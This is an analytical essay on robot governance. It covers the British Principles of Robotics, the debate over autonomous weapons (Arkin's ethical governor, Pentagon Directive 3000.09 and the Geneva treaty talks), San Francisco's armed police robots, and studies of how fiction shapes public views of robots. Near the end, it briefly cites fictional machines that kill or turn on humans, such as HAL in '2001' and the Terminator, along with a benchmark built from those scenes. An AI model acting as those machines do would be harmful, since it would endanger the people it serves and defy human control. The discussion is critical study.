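A British group wrote rules "for robotics (not robots)" instead of imitating Asimov's laws. In September 2010 two public research funders, the EPSRC (for engineering and the physical sciences) and the AHRC (for the arts and humanities), held a retreat for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group published five principles online in 2011, and later in a journal as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). Alan Winfield, who later built the robot that rescued others from a hole, was one of the 14 authors.

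Each principle has a "semi-legal" wording and a looser one for the general public. The table paraphrases both.

| | Semi-legal wording | Public wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security | Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security reasons |
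| 2 | Humans are the responsible agents, not robots. Robots' design and, as far as practicable, their operation should comply with existing laws and fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy | Robots' design and operation should comply with existing law, including privacy |
| 3 | Robots are products. Their designers should use processes that assure safety and security | Robots are products and, like others, should be safe and secure by design |
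| 4 | Robots are manufactured artefacts. Their design should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and it should be transparent that they are machines | Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should use the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users |
| 5 | Every robot should have a person with legal responsibility for it | People should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot |

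The two versions don't quite match. A company that sold a patrol robot with an optional gun could argue that it hadn't designed the robot "primarily" to harm anyone and so had met the semi-legal rule on weapons, though it would arguably still break the public one. The semi-legal rule on deception calls for transparency about every robot, while the public one forbids only exploitation. Someone who read only the public version would underestimate what the group wanted from makers of robot companions.

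### Why the law should address humans

Boden and colleagues argue against Asimov's laws on both practical grounds and principle. The practical argument is that the laws don't work, because a robot can't know all the ways a person might come to harm, and it can't obey every order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. Better robots could weaken this argument.

The argument of principle applies however clever robots are. A robot is a tool, so any law must apply to the humans who design and use it, whereas Asimov's laws treat robots "as if they were people". When a robot breaks the law, one or more humans are always responsible. Murphy and Woods had reached a similar conclusion by asking what accountability involves. An accountable person expects others to demand an explanation and knows that a poor one will have consequences. Nobody can fine a lifting robot or damage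 its career, but its maker will probably change the design after paying for one injury, such as a broken hip.

In its commentaries, the group explained how it meant the rules to work. A care robot might usefully watch a vulnerable person around the clock and send the data to a hospital, but its designer has to balance that against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, perhaps with an off-switch and a limit on how long anyone keeps the data. Parents who buy a robot for a child to play with may be responsible for supervising.

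The rule on deception took the longest to write. The group didn't want to ban robot pets, which may comfort people who can't keep a real one. But it worried that a manufacturer could wait until a user had grown attached and then announce that the robot had needs that cost money. The group therefore thought owners should always be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what the machine really is. It wasn't sure how to make this possible, but suggested visible bar codes or a public database of what each robot does.

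*Principles of Robotics* favours registering robots the way Britain registers cars, with a record of who is responsible for each one. Britain has no equivalent register for dogs. If a delivery robot knocked someone down, the victim could look up the responsible person and approach them first, even if a court later divided the blame between the designer and an owner who had modified the machine.

### Weapons and the national-security exception

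The group was strict about weapons in civilian life. It acknowledged that its rule would limit what companies could sell, but considered this essential if people were to accept robots as safe. It also deleted a phrase that would have secured the right of makers or owners to build "self-defence" into a robot, for example with taser shocks against thieves. The deleted phrase resembled Langford's joke that a robot would defend itself because it was expensive. The group noted that a complete ban on arming robots to protect themselves goes further than existing law, under which a court would ask whether the owner had a reasonable excuse.

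The rule is much more lenient towards states. The authors distinguish killing in war from other killing, but they don't define national security or say who should decide when the exception applies. The exception resembles the rule for Terry Pratchett's golem, which may harm people if the proper authority orders it to. The Korean sentry robot that Kerr had asked about in 2007 would easily fit the exception, as would nearly any weapon a defence ministry wanted to buy. The rule therefore mainly restricts private companies and individuals.

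The group added seven messages for roboticists, several of them about reputation. One is that bad practice hurts everybody. The commentary on it cites scientists who work on genetically modified crops and whose statements, in the authors' view, no longer carry any weight in the press. In another, roboticists commit to contacting journalists who publish false accounts of robots.

### The review of 2016 and 2017

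In 2016 the roboticist Tony Prescott organised a workshop on revising the principles, and the journal *Connection Science* published commentaries the next year alongside the original text. In one of them, the philosopher Vincent Müller argued that the principles mix legal obligations with ethical demands and should separate the two.

The rule on compliance tells designers that robots "should" comply with existing law, but compliance is already compulsory, so the word makes a duty sound like advice. The rule on weapons uses the same "should" for something the law doesn't require. A manufacturer reading the list can't tell which rules it could be taken to court for breaking and which are only recommendations. ISO's drafters avoid this problem by distinguishing "must" from "should".

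The authors had already given part of a reply in their commentaries, which note that their position on self-defence goes beyond the law. They also explained that they restated legal duties because designers are not lawyers and need reminding that a robot that does its task as well as possible may still violate someone's rights. A reminder can be useful without being a new rule, but this explanation supports Müller's proposal more than it answers it, since a reminder works better if readers know that it is one.

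Prescott himself objected to the idea that robots are just tools. He argued that some robots may come to have psychological capacities that ordinary tools lack, and that people may treat robots as more than tools even when they are obviously machines. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it weakens the conclusion about responsibility less, since that conclusion could hold even if robots aren't just tools. A dog isn't a tool and has a mind of its own, but its owner can still be held legally responsible when it bites someone.

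In 2011, Boden and colleagues described the rules as a living document, meant to inform debate rather than serve as "hard-and-fast laws". In 2017 they reprinted them with only minor corrections for grammar and consistency, and said the paper's purpose was not to revise them. By then BSI had incorporated the principles into BS 8611.

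## Armed robots and the exception for the state, 2007 to 2026

The British principles of 2011 made an exception for robots that states build as weapons, but didn't cover how those robots should behave. Roboticists and armies had already been working on that question for several years. Most of the debate is about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A drone whose pilot picks every target isn't an autonomous weapon, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI or look like a robot.

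Some of these weapons are old. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, head of the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites antipersonnel mines and warship defences that fire at incoming missiles. He worries more about newer weapons that seek out targets. A loitering munition can search for an enemy radar and dive onto it, even if the radar is on a building that civilians also use.

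### Arkin's case for a robot soldier

In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, published a design for an armed robot that would obey the laws of war. It only had to break those laws less often than human soldiers do; Arkin didn't expect it to be infallible. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) called this a low standard but an important one.

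*Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot would not be frightened, exhausted or vengeful, and it could record what the soldiers around it did.

Arkin also argued that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who sees someone running towards a checkpoint may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait, and if the person then attacked, the army would lose a machine. This is the opposite of Langford's joke, in which a robot shoots to protect itself because it is expensive. Arkin's argument depends on the army being willing to lose robots, and it might be less willing if they were as expensive as Speedy.

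The survey shows that soldiers behave badly, but it doesn't show that robots would behave better. Machines can also kill the wrong people, though in different ways. Lin and colleagues mention a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in October 2007, killing nine soldiers on its own side and wounding 14.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin called the central part of the design an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

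The governor uses two kinds of constraint, which people write in advance in a logical form. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and the orders for a particular mission, such as an instruction to attack armed enemy vehicles in a certain valley. The robot may attack only if both of these hold:

- the attack violates no prohibition
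- at least one obligation calls for the attack

Arkin's robot can shoot only if a written obligation fits the situation and no constraint forbids it, whereas Weld and Etzioni's softbot could do anything its constraints didn't forbid.

If an attack passes both tests, the governor checks it for proportionality, the legal rule against harming civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and protected buildings. If even the best combination would do too much damage for a target of that importance, the robot does not fire.

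Here is how this would work for an invented drone with orders to attack armed vehicles in one valley.

| What the sensors report | Prohibition violated? | Obligation applies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles on an empty road in the valley | No | Yes | Chooses a weapon and attacks |
| The same vehicles in a cemetery | Yes | Yes | Holds fire |
| Armed vehicles in the next valley | No | No | Holds fire |
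| Armed vehicles beside an occupied farmhouse, with only a large bomb available | No | Yes | Holds fire after the proportionality check |

In 2006 American forces in Afghanistan held their fire on suspected Taliban fighters who had gathered for a funeral, and Arkin's team tested the governor on a similar cemetery scene in simulation. Arkin also let an operator override the governor when it blocked an attack, but the operator would have to give a reason, which the system would record.

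The other columns in the table depend on the first. The governor's design assumes that other software has already recognised the vehicles as armed and the cemetery as a cemetery, and has correctly estimated how likely those identifications are to be right. A simulation can supply this information, but it is hard to obtain on a battlefield.

Suppose a town contains 980 civilians and 20 fighters, and the software classifies each person correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will identify 19 of the fighters but also label 49 civilians as fighters, so 72 per cent of the people labelled as fighters will be civilians. The governor could apply every rule correctly and still approve attacks on those civilians. Arkin wanted the robot to be very certain before it fired, which would reduce such mistakes as long as the software's estimates of its own certainty were accurate in a place where it had never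 been used.

### Sharkey, Asaro and Human Rights Watch

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argued that better cameras alone wouldn't enable a robot to recognise civilians, because the law doesn't define a civilian in a way a programmer could use. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians essentially as people who aren't combatants, so soldiers have to judge from behaviour and context whether, for example, a man with a rifle is a combatant or is guarding sheep.

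Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that does the least harm to bystanders, and a search like the governor's can help with that. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths at all. The governor can't start without a number for the target's importance, so a person still has to solve the hard problem, perhaps days earlier and without knowing who will be nearby.

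Even when the decision to activate a weapon was sound, the delay before it attacks causes problems. Gisel points out that a combatant may surrender or be wounded in that time, and the law then protects them. A robot would have to recognise signs of surrender that a soldier might notice, such as raised hands.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, objected in principle. He argued in 2012 that the law of war assumes a human being will consider the particular person and situation before killing, much as a court must hear a case before it passes sentence. On this view, even a machine that made no mistakes would kill people arbitrarily.

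Human Rights Watch took up several of these arguments in *Losing Humanity* (2012) and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. It also asked who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing, since the commander, programmer and manufacturer could each say they hadn't foreseen what the robot would do.

In 2013 Arkin agreed that no robot was yet good enough and supported a moratorium until one was. But he thought a ban was premature because it would rule out machines that might save civilians. He wanted to confine these machines at first to narrow tasks alongside human soldiers.

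This is a good answer to the doubts about perception, because human soldiers misidentify people too and it is fair to compare robots with them. That comparison would be hard to make, though, since nobody has a reliable count of soldiers' mistakes in the situations where an army would use the robots. The argument also doesn't answer Asaro. If robots did kill fewer civilians, his principle would mean accepting extra deaths so that a human made each decision. Arkin plainly would not accept them, and more research on sensors can't settle that disagreement.

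### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

In November 2012, within days of *Losing Humanity*, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it revised in January 2023. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to approve each attack, though many people read it that way.

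The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American officials have said the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. They also distinguish judgment from control. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to attack tanks in an empty stretch of desert for two hours has judged where, when and why to use force. That could be enough under the directive, even if nobody watches the drone. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* notes that the wording falls well short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

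The directive works mainly through its procedures. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack.

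An inspector could check many of these requirements, as with the clauses of a safety standard. But the department writes the rules, applies them to itself and can change them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that.

According to NDTV, an April 2026 revision of the US armed forces' targeting doctrine envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

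Keeping a human in the loop doesn't prevent terrible mistakes. Weeks before the April revision, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. If the official's description is right, a human decided to attack.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some evidence of how closely the department follows its own guidance. It describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six "responsible AI" tenets from 2021, which are separate from Directive 3000.09. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten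 projects are too few to give a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. The gaps are not very surprising, though, because the office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules for lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2016 they decided to set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 they had agreed on non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons.

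The governments could not agree on a treaty. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, and the matter went back to the experts. In 2023 the governments gave the expert group until the next review conference, in 2026, to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that this limited the talks to a low ambition for three years.

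The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting the negotiations.

The conference ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November and did not agree to negotiate an instrument. In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the conference's president, Julien Thoni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The experts will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement,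 though the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

### What blocks a treaty

The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, whereas ISO puts its draft standards to a vote. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), campaigners counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. Under ISO's thresholds for an enquiry draft, exactly 95 votes in favour would have passed a treaty unless at least 32 of the other 33 parties had voted against it.

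A different voting rule wouldn't remove the disagreement, however. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). All three are large arms producers and would give up more than most of the countries in favour. Opponents of a treaty also argue that humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use.

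That is true, but it leaves each government to decide whether its own weapon can meet those requirements. The ICRC instead wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would be fairly easy to apply, because it depends on what the weapon's sensors look for. Governments would probably argue for years about how much unpredictability the other ban should allow.

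They also disagree about what they are regulating. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that even the Pentagon's definitions need updating. A narrow definition would let a maker escape the rules by adding a button for a human to press, while a broad one could cover missile defences that navies have used for decades.

Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, perhaps through the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Governments did something similar for antipersonnel mines in the 1990s. Such a treaty would not bind the countries that refused to join, which would probably include those with the most advanced weapons. It might still make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. The argument for staying is that a protocol that included the military powers would do more, but they have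 had since 2014 to accept one and have not done so.

### The understanding between Trump and Xi

While the Geneva talks were under way, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, gives his account of the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

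The evidence for this agreement is thin. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares the agreement with a narrower understanding of November 2024, in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

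What Bessent described would restrict very little, even if both leaders meant exactly that. A human who approved an operation on Monday would have been involved in launching it, and the autonomous weapons could choose their own targets for the rest of the week. The two governments would have to settle which operations count as major, whether someone must approve each attack, and how to check compliance, none of which they have explained in public.

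### San Francisco's armed police robots

Police forces face the same question in peacetime. In July 2016 the Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. California later required its police to get local approval for policies on military-style equipment, so San Francisco's police had to write down their rules for robots.

An early draft of San Francisco's policy on police robots said that they could not use force against anyone. The police replaced this with a rule allowing deadly force when a risk to the lives of the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other option. They did not plan to fit robots with guns, but a robot could carry explosives. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three, after adding that only a few senior officers could authorise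 deadly force. Protests followed, and a week later the board barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

An officer would have steered these robots by remote control, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them. A human would have made every decision to kill, which is what many campaigners demand of armies. Much of the opposition was to giving the police another way to kill people. Distance might make killing easier, just as Lin and colleagues worried that robots would make it easier for a country to go to war. But an officer who isn't in danger has less reason to shoot in a panic, which is close to Arkin's argument about self-preservation.

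### How close Langford came

Langford's First Law spares authorised government personnel and has the robot kill intruders. Part of it describes real weapons well. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to guard against unauthorised people taking control of a weapon, so real armed robots, like Langford's, should obey only authorised people. Autonomous weapons also attack whatever matches a preset description, such as the signal of an enemy radar. In Langford's law, the description is a person without a pass. An antipersonnel mine is less selective, since it will kill whoever sets it off, including people on the side that laid it.

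Langford's joke about self-defence also has a counterpart in the 2023 directive, which does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This exemption applies only to weapons that target equipment. A robot boat could use it to shoot down a drone, but not to shoot a person, as Langford's robot would to protect itself.

The joke matches the law of war much less closely. Crossing a fence doesn't make anyone a combatant, so the six-year-old who wanders into the laboratory grounds remains a civilian. An enemy soldier who climbs the same fence and then surrenders is also protected. Langford's robot kills intruders without weighing their deaths against anything, while an army must call off an attack on a genuine target if it would kill too many bystanders. The rules are stricter outside war, and San Francisco's short-lived policy would have required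 an imminent threat to life.

Unlike Langford's laws, real rules identify who would be responsible for a death, at least on paper. Officials have to approve the weapon, and a commander has to answer for using it. Human Rights Watch's objection still applies if each of them can blame the software. The group's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots before the Geneva conference, again listed the erosion of accountability among the dangers.

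Under existing law, a government could say that it would switch on a guard robot like Langford's only when no civilians were nearby, and critics might be unable to disprove this until the robot killed a civilian. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would let an inspector reject the robot based on its design.

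## What fiction does to expectations of robots, 2010 to 2026

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten people. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on such weapons, has wondered in a book whether people would fear them as much without the *Terminator* films. The passage, quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), gives his impression rather than a measurement.

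Fiction could change what people think robots can do, how much they fear or trust robots, or which policies they support. A survey can show that people who know more fictional robots hold different opinions, but to show that fiction changed those opinions, researchers need an experiment in which they choose what each participant sees.

### What people think robots can do

Most people have seen far more robots on screen than in person. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, surveyed 433 people of European background, mostly young and well educated. Only 11 per cent had met a social robot, one that can interact and communicate with people, but the average respondent knew 7 of the 16 robot films and series listed.

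In 2010, Kriz and colleagues compared robots in films with people's expectations of real robots. According to Horstmann and Krämer's summary, films consistently gave robots humanlike mental abilities, and these portrayals correlated with what respondents expected.

Horstmann and Krämer combined three kinds of experience into one measure: contact with real robots, news reports and documentaries about them, and knowledge of fictional robots. People with more experience rated robots' skills more highly, by 0.36 for each standard deviation of experience, and people who gave higher ratings were more likely to expect robots in their daily lives. Fiction contributed most to the combined measure and real contact least, but the 0.36 applies to all three together, so it doesn't show how much is due to films.

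The expectations were also moderate. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated robots' humanlike skills at 1.56 on average and their machine-like skills at 3.56.

Horstmann and Krämer write in their summary that media experience "leads to" high expectations of robots, but they later acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment can't establish cause. People who already have high expectations may seek out films about robots. The questions also came in a fixed order, so thinking about film robots may have influenced later answers.

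Videos of real robots can mislead people too. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) reports an experiment with 9,341 adults in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Each watched 12 videos of robots at work. Some were computer-generated, and in some of the real ones a person was steering the robot by remote control. A randomly chosen group saw a note on each video disclosing this.

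Without the notes, people recognised only 36.5 per cent of the computer-generated videos. They were right 52.4 per cent of the time about whether someone was steering the robot, barely better than chance. They judged the range of tasks a robot could do correctly in 28 per cent of cases, overestimated it in 35 per cent, and presumably underestimated it in the remaining 37 per cent.

The notes reduced overestimates of the tasks by only 1.1 percentage points, and this benefit faded when people then watched videos without notes. Undisclosed tricks therefore seem to explain only a small part of the error. Everyone in the experiment watched videos, so it can't show what people would have believed without them. Nakajima worked for the institute that made the real videos, which allowed checks on how each had been filmed but left other companies' videos untested.

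### Fear and trust

Horstmann and Krämer also asked whether people expected robots to break free and threaten humanity. The more fictional villains participants knew, such as HAL 9000 or the Terminator, the more they expected this. Each extra villain known went with a rise of 0.08 points on a five-point scale, so someone who knew all nine on the list would score about 0.7 higher than an otherwise similar person who knew none. But together, all the factors they tested explained less than 6 per cent of the variation between people. Knowing villains didn't predict general unease about humanoid robots, which was lower among people who liked technology.

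In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) surveyed 379 older Americans, whose average age was 66, and found that those who recalled more film robots were less anxious about robots. According to Penn State's *Hooray Hollywood robots*, participants could list up to three films. Of the 379, 160 remembered one, 129 remembered two and 90 remembered three. Because everyone remembered at least one, the survey can't compare them with people who remembered none.

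Anxiety was also lower among people who recalled sympathetic or humanlike robots. The researchers suggested that designers might include features that remind older people of robots in films. That advice assumes the films calmed people, but people already relaxed about robots may have watched or remembered more of these films.

A few experiments have tested whether stories can change feelings about robots. In *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025), participants watched videos and read short scenes about humanlike service robots. Their negative attitudes then fell by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and their sense of connection to the robots rose by about 0.8. *Meaning through fiction* compared people who watched a full-length robot film with people who watched another film, and those who saw the robot film came away with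 a clearer idea of what humanoid robots were. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), 1,151 people read positive or negative news articles about working with robots, and the slant affected how they weighed the risks against the benefits.

Experiments like these support a causal claim better than the surveys do, but a change in someone's feelings just after a video may not last until they meet a robot. Warmer feelings aren't always an improvement, because a manufacturer could use appealing stories to win trust for a lifting robot that drops people.

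Fiction may also affect which futures people can picture, whether or not they expect them to happen. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, and asked separately what was likely to happen. Students readily described uprisings and machine dictatorships for the bad future, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Most offered better health care or help with the washing-up for the good one.

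Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. But most thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they tended to place the worst scenarios 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed relentlessly negative. The later group relied less on films and more on their own experience with programs such as ChatGPT.

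The sample is small and young, and many other things changed between the two sets of interviews. Still, the difference between imagining and expecting may help explain why people who constantly talk about the Terminator can score low on surveys of what they believe. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, similarly concludes that fiction's influence on the public is complex and depends heavily on context.

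### Which policies people support

The best evidence on policy comes from an experiment on "killer robots" by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who describe it in Good Authority, a politics site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, calling the weapons "killer robots" for only some respondents. They also asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, to bring the films to mind, and half afterwards.

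Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that people supported a campaign for a ban just as much when its name didn't include "killer robots".

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the keenest viewers. The link with viewing is only a correlation, since Young and Carpenter didn't control how much science fiction people had watched. They tested the reminder experimentally, but its effect appeared only in a small subgroup, where chance findings are more common, so the result needs repeating. With about 500 people in each half of the experiment, they could also easily have missed an overall difference of four or five percentage points.

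These results count against the accusation that campaigners created public fear with a phrase. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, many of which would make sense to someone who had never seen a robot film.

But treaties depend more directly on officials and campaigners than on the public, and films could influence a few hundred people in Geneva more or less than they influence the average American. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. The campaign certainly used films; in 2014, for example, its website carried a post entitled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Interviews can show how campaigners use fiction, but not what they would have demanded without it.

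### How a British standard became an heir to Asimov

BS 8611, the British guide to assessing a robot's ethical risks, shows how a policy text can become associated with fiction. BSI published it on 30 April 2016 (BSI catalogue entry, *Robots and robotic devices*, 2016). BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation* introduced the guide by discussing automation and a fourth industrial revolution. A week after publication, Crandall's *BSI standard tackles ethical hazards of robots* (2016) described it to facilities managers in similar terms.

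Press coverage changed in September 2016, after a robotics conference in Oxford. The Guardian's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* began with Asimov's "basic rules of good robot behaviour" and said that BSI had now issued "a more official version". IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe* described the standard as written "along similar lines" to the Three Laws. Digital Trends' *Forget Asimov's Three Laws, the U.K. issues official ethics guidance on robots* also opened by reciting the laws.

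Like the journalists, Alan Winfield compares BS 8611 with Asimov's laws, calling it "a bit more sophisticated" because it sets out how to do an ethical risk assessment (extract reposted on Robohub by Perlongo, 2016).

According to Slashdot's *UK Standards Body Issues Official Guidance On Robot Ethics*, Digital Trends wrote that the guidelines "start by echoing" Asimov's Three Laws. The supposed echo, a sentence advising that robots should not be designed solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, comes from the British principles of robotics, which BS 8611 incorporates. The press had credited Asimov with a rule written by Boden and colleagues, who thought his laws didn't work.

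The British rule and the First Law also require different things. A lifting robot that drops a patient breaks the First Law, but its designer hasn't broken the British rule, because the designer was trying to build a lift, not a weapon. Someone who read only the opening of the Guardian's article could reasonably think BSI had written commands for robots to obey. Nobody seems to have measured how many readers thought so.

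Asimov appeared in headlines months after the committee had finished its text. His influence on the text was indirect and mostly negative. Boden and colleagues thought nobody could discuss robot governance without considering his laws, so they explained why they rejected them. The European Parliament went further in 2017 and mentioned robots from literature in a resolution.

### The android fallacy

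A lawmaker who expects commands for robots may also start to hold robots responsible. In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2013), law professor Neil Richards and roboticist William Smart called this kind of mistake the "android fallacy": treating a robot as a person because it looks or behaves like one. Like the British principles, the paper treats robots as tools, however human they seem.

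Suppose two delivery robots run the same software, but one has a face and a name, and each knocks down a pedestrian. In both cases a court needs to know who wrote the software, who tested it and who sent the robot onto a crowded pavement. The face doesn't change who could have prevented the accident, although it tempts people to ask what that robot was thinking or whether it was careless.

Judging robots by appearances is especially risky because people are bad at it. In Nakajima's experiment, participants could hardly tell whether a robot was acting by itself or a human was controlling it, a distinction that could matter a great deal to a court deciding whom to blame.

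It's less clear that fiction causes the fallacy. Horstmann and Krämer's participants knew many film robots but still rated real ones very low on humanlike abilities. People can say "the robot decided" without believing that it has a mind, just as they say that a car refuses to start. This way of speaking causes trouble when a statute uses it and someone has to apply it literally.

Calling a robot a tool is also a comparison, and it has limits. A hammer doesn't change its behaviour after it is sold, but a robot that learns might do something that neither its maker nor its owner foresaw. Richards and Smart's warning rules out blaming the robot, but a court would still have to divide the cost between the people involved. The law can also treat something as a person for limited purposes without assuming that it has feelings. A company, for example, can own property and be sued.

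### The case for fiction

Computing researchers have rarely mentioned fictional robots in their publications. In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) searched a large library of computing publications for 18 famous fictional robots. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications between 1973 and 2017, about two publications a year. Philosophical papers mentioned the robots more often than technical ones did. Most mentions were neutral or optimistic, and Mubin and colleagues thought that researchers were neglecting the darker stories. The count misses any influence that researchers didn't write down.

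Those stories could be useful for testing because their writers have already worked hard to imagine how a machine might go wrong. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) draws on 824 works, including films, novels and some science books, for 9,056 questions about what a robot or AI should do. In one question based on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spacecraft's computer has killed a crew member, and another is outside asking to come back in. An AI model recalled the scene, described the machine's decision and generated alternatives. People then said which actions they would accept, and the fictional machines' choices were acceptable only 21.2 per cent of the time.

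That figure reflects what makes a good plot, not how often real machines misbehave. The questions have other weaknesses. The model worked from memory and sometimes got the story wrong, for example by giving the computer network in *The Terminator* a kinder motive for launching a nuclear attack. People labelled answers to only 51 of the questions, and the researchers kept only unanimous labels, which leaves out the dilemmas that divide people. These faults matter less if an engineer uses the questions to find failures than if a company uses a high score to prove that its robot is safe.

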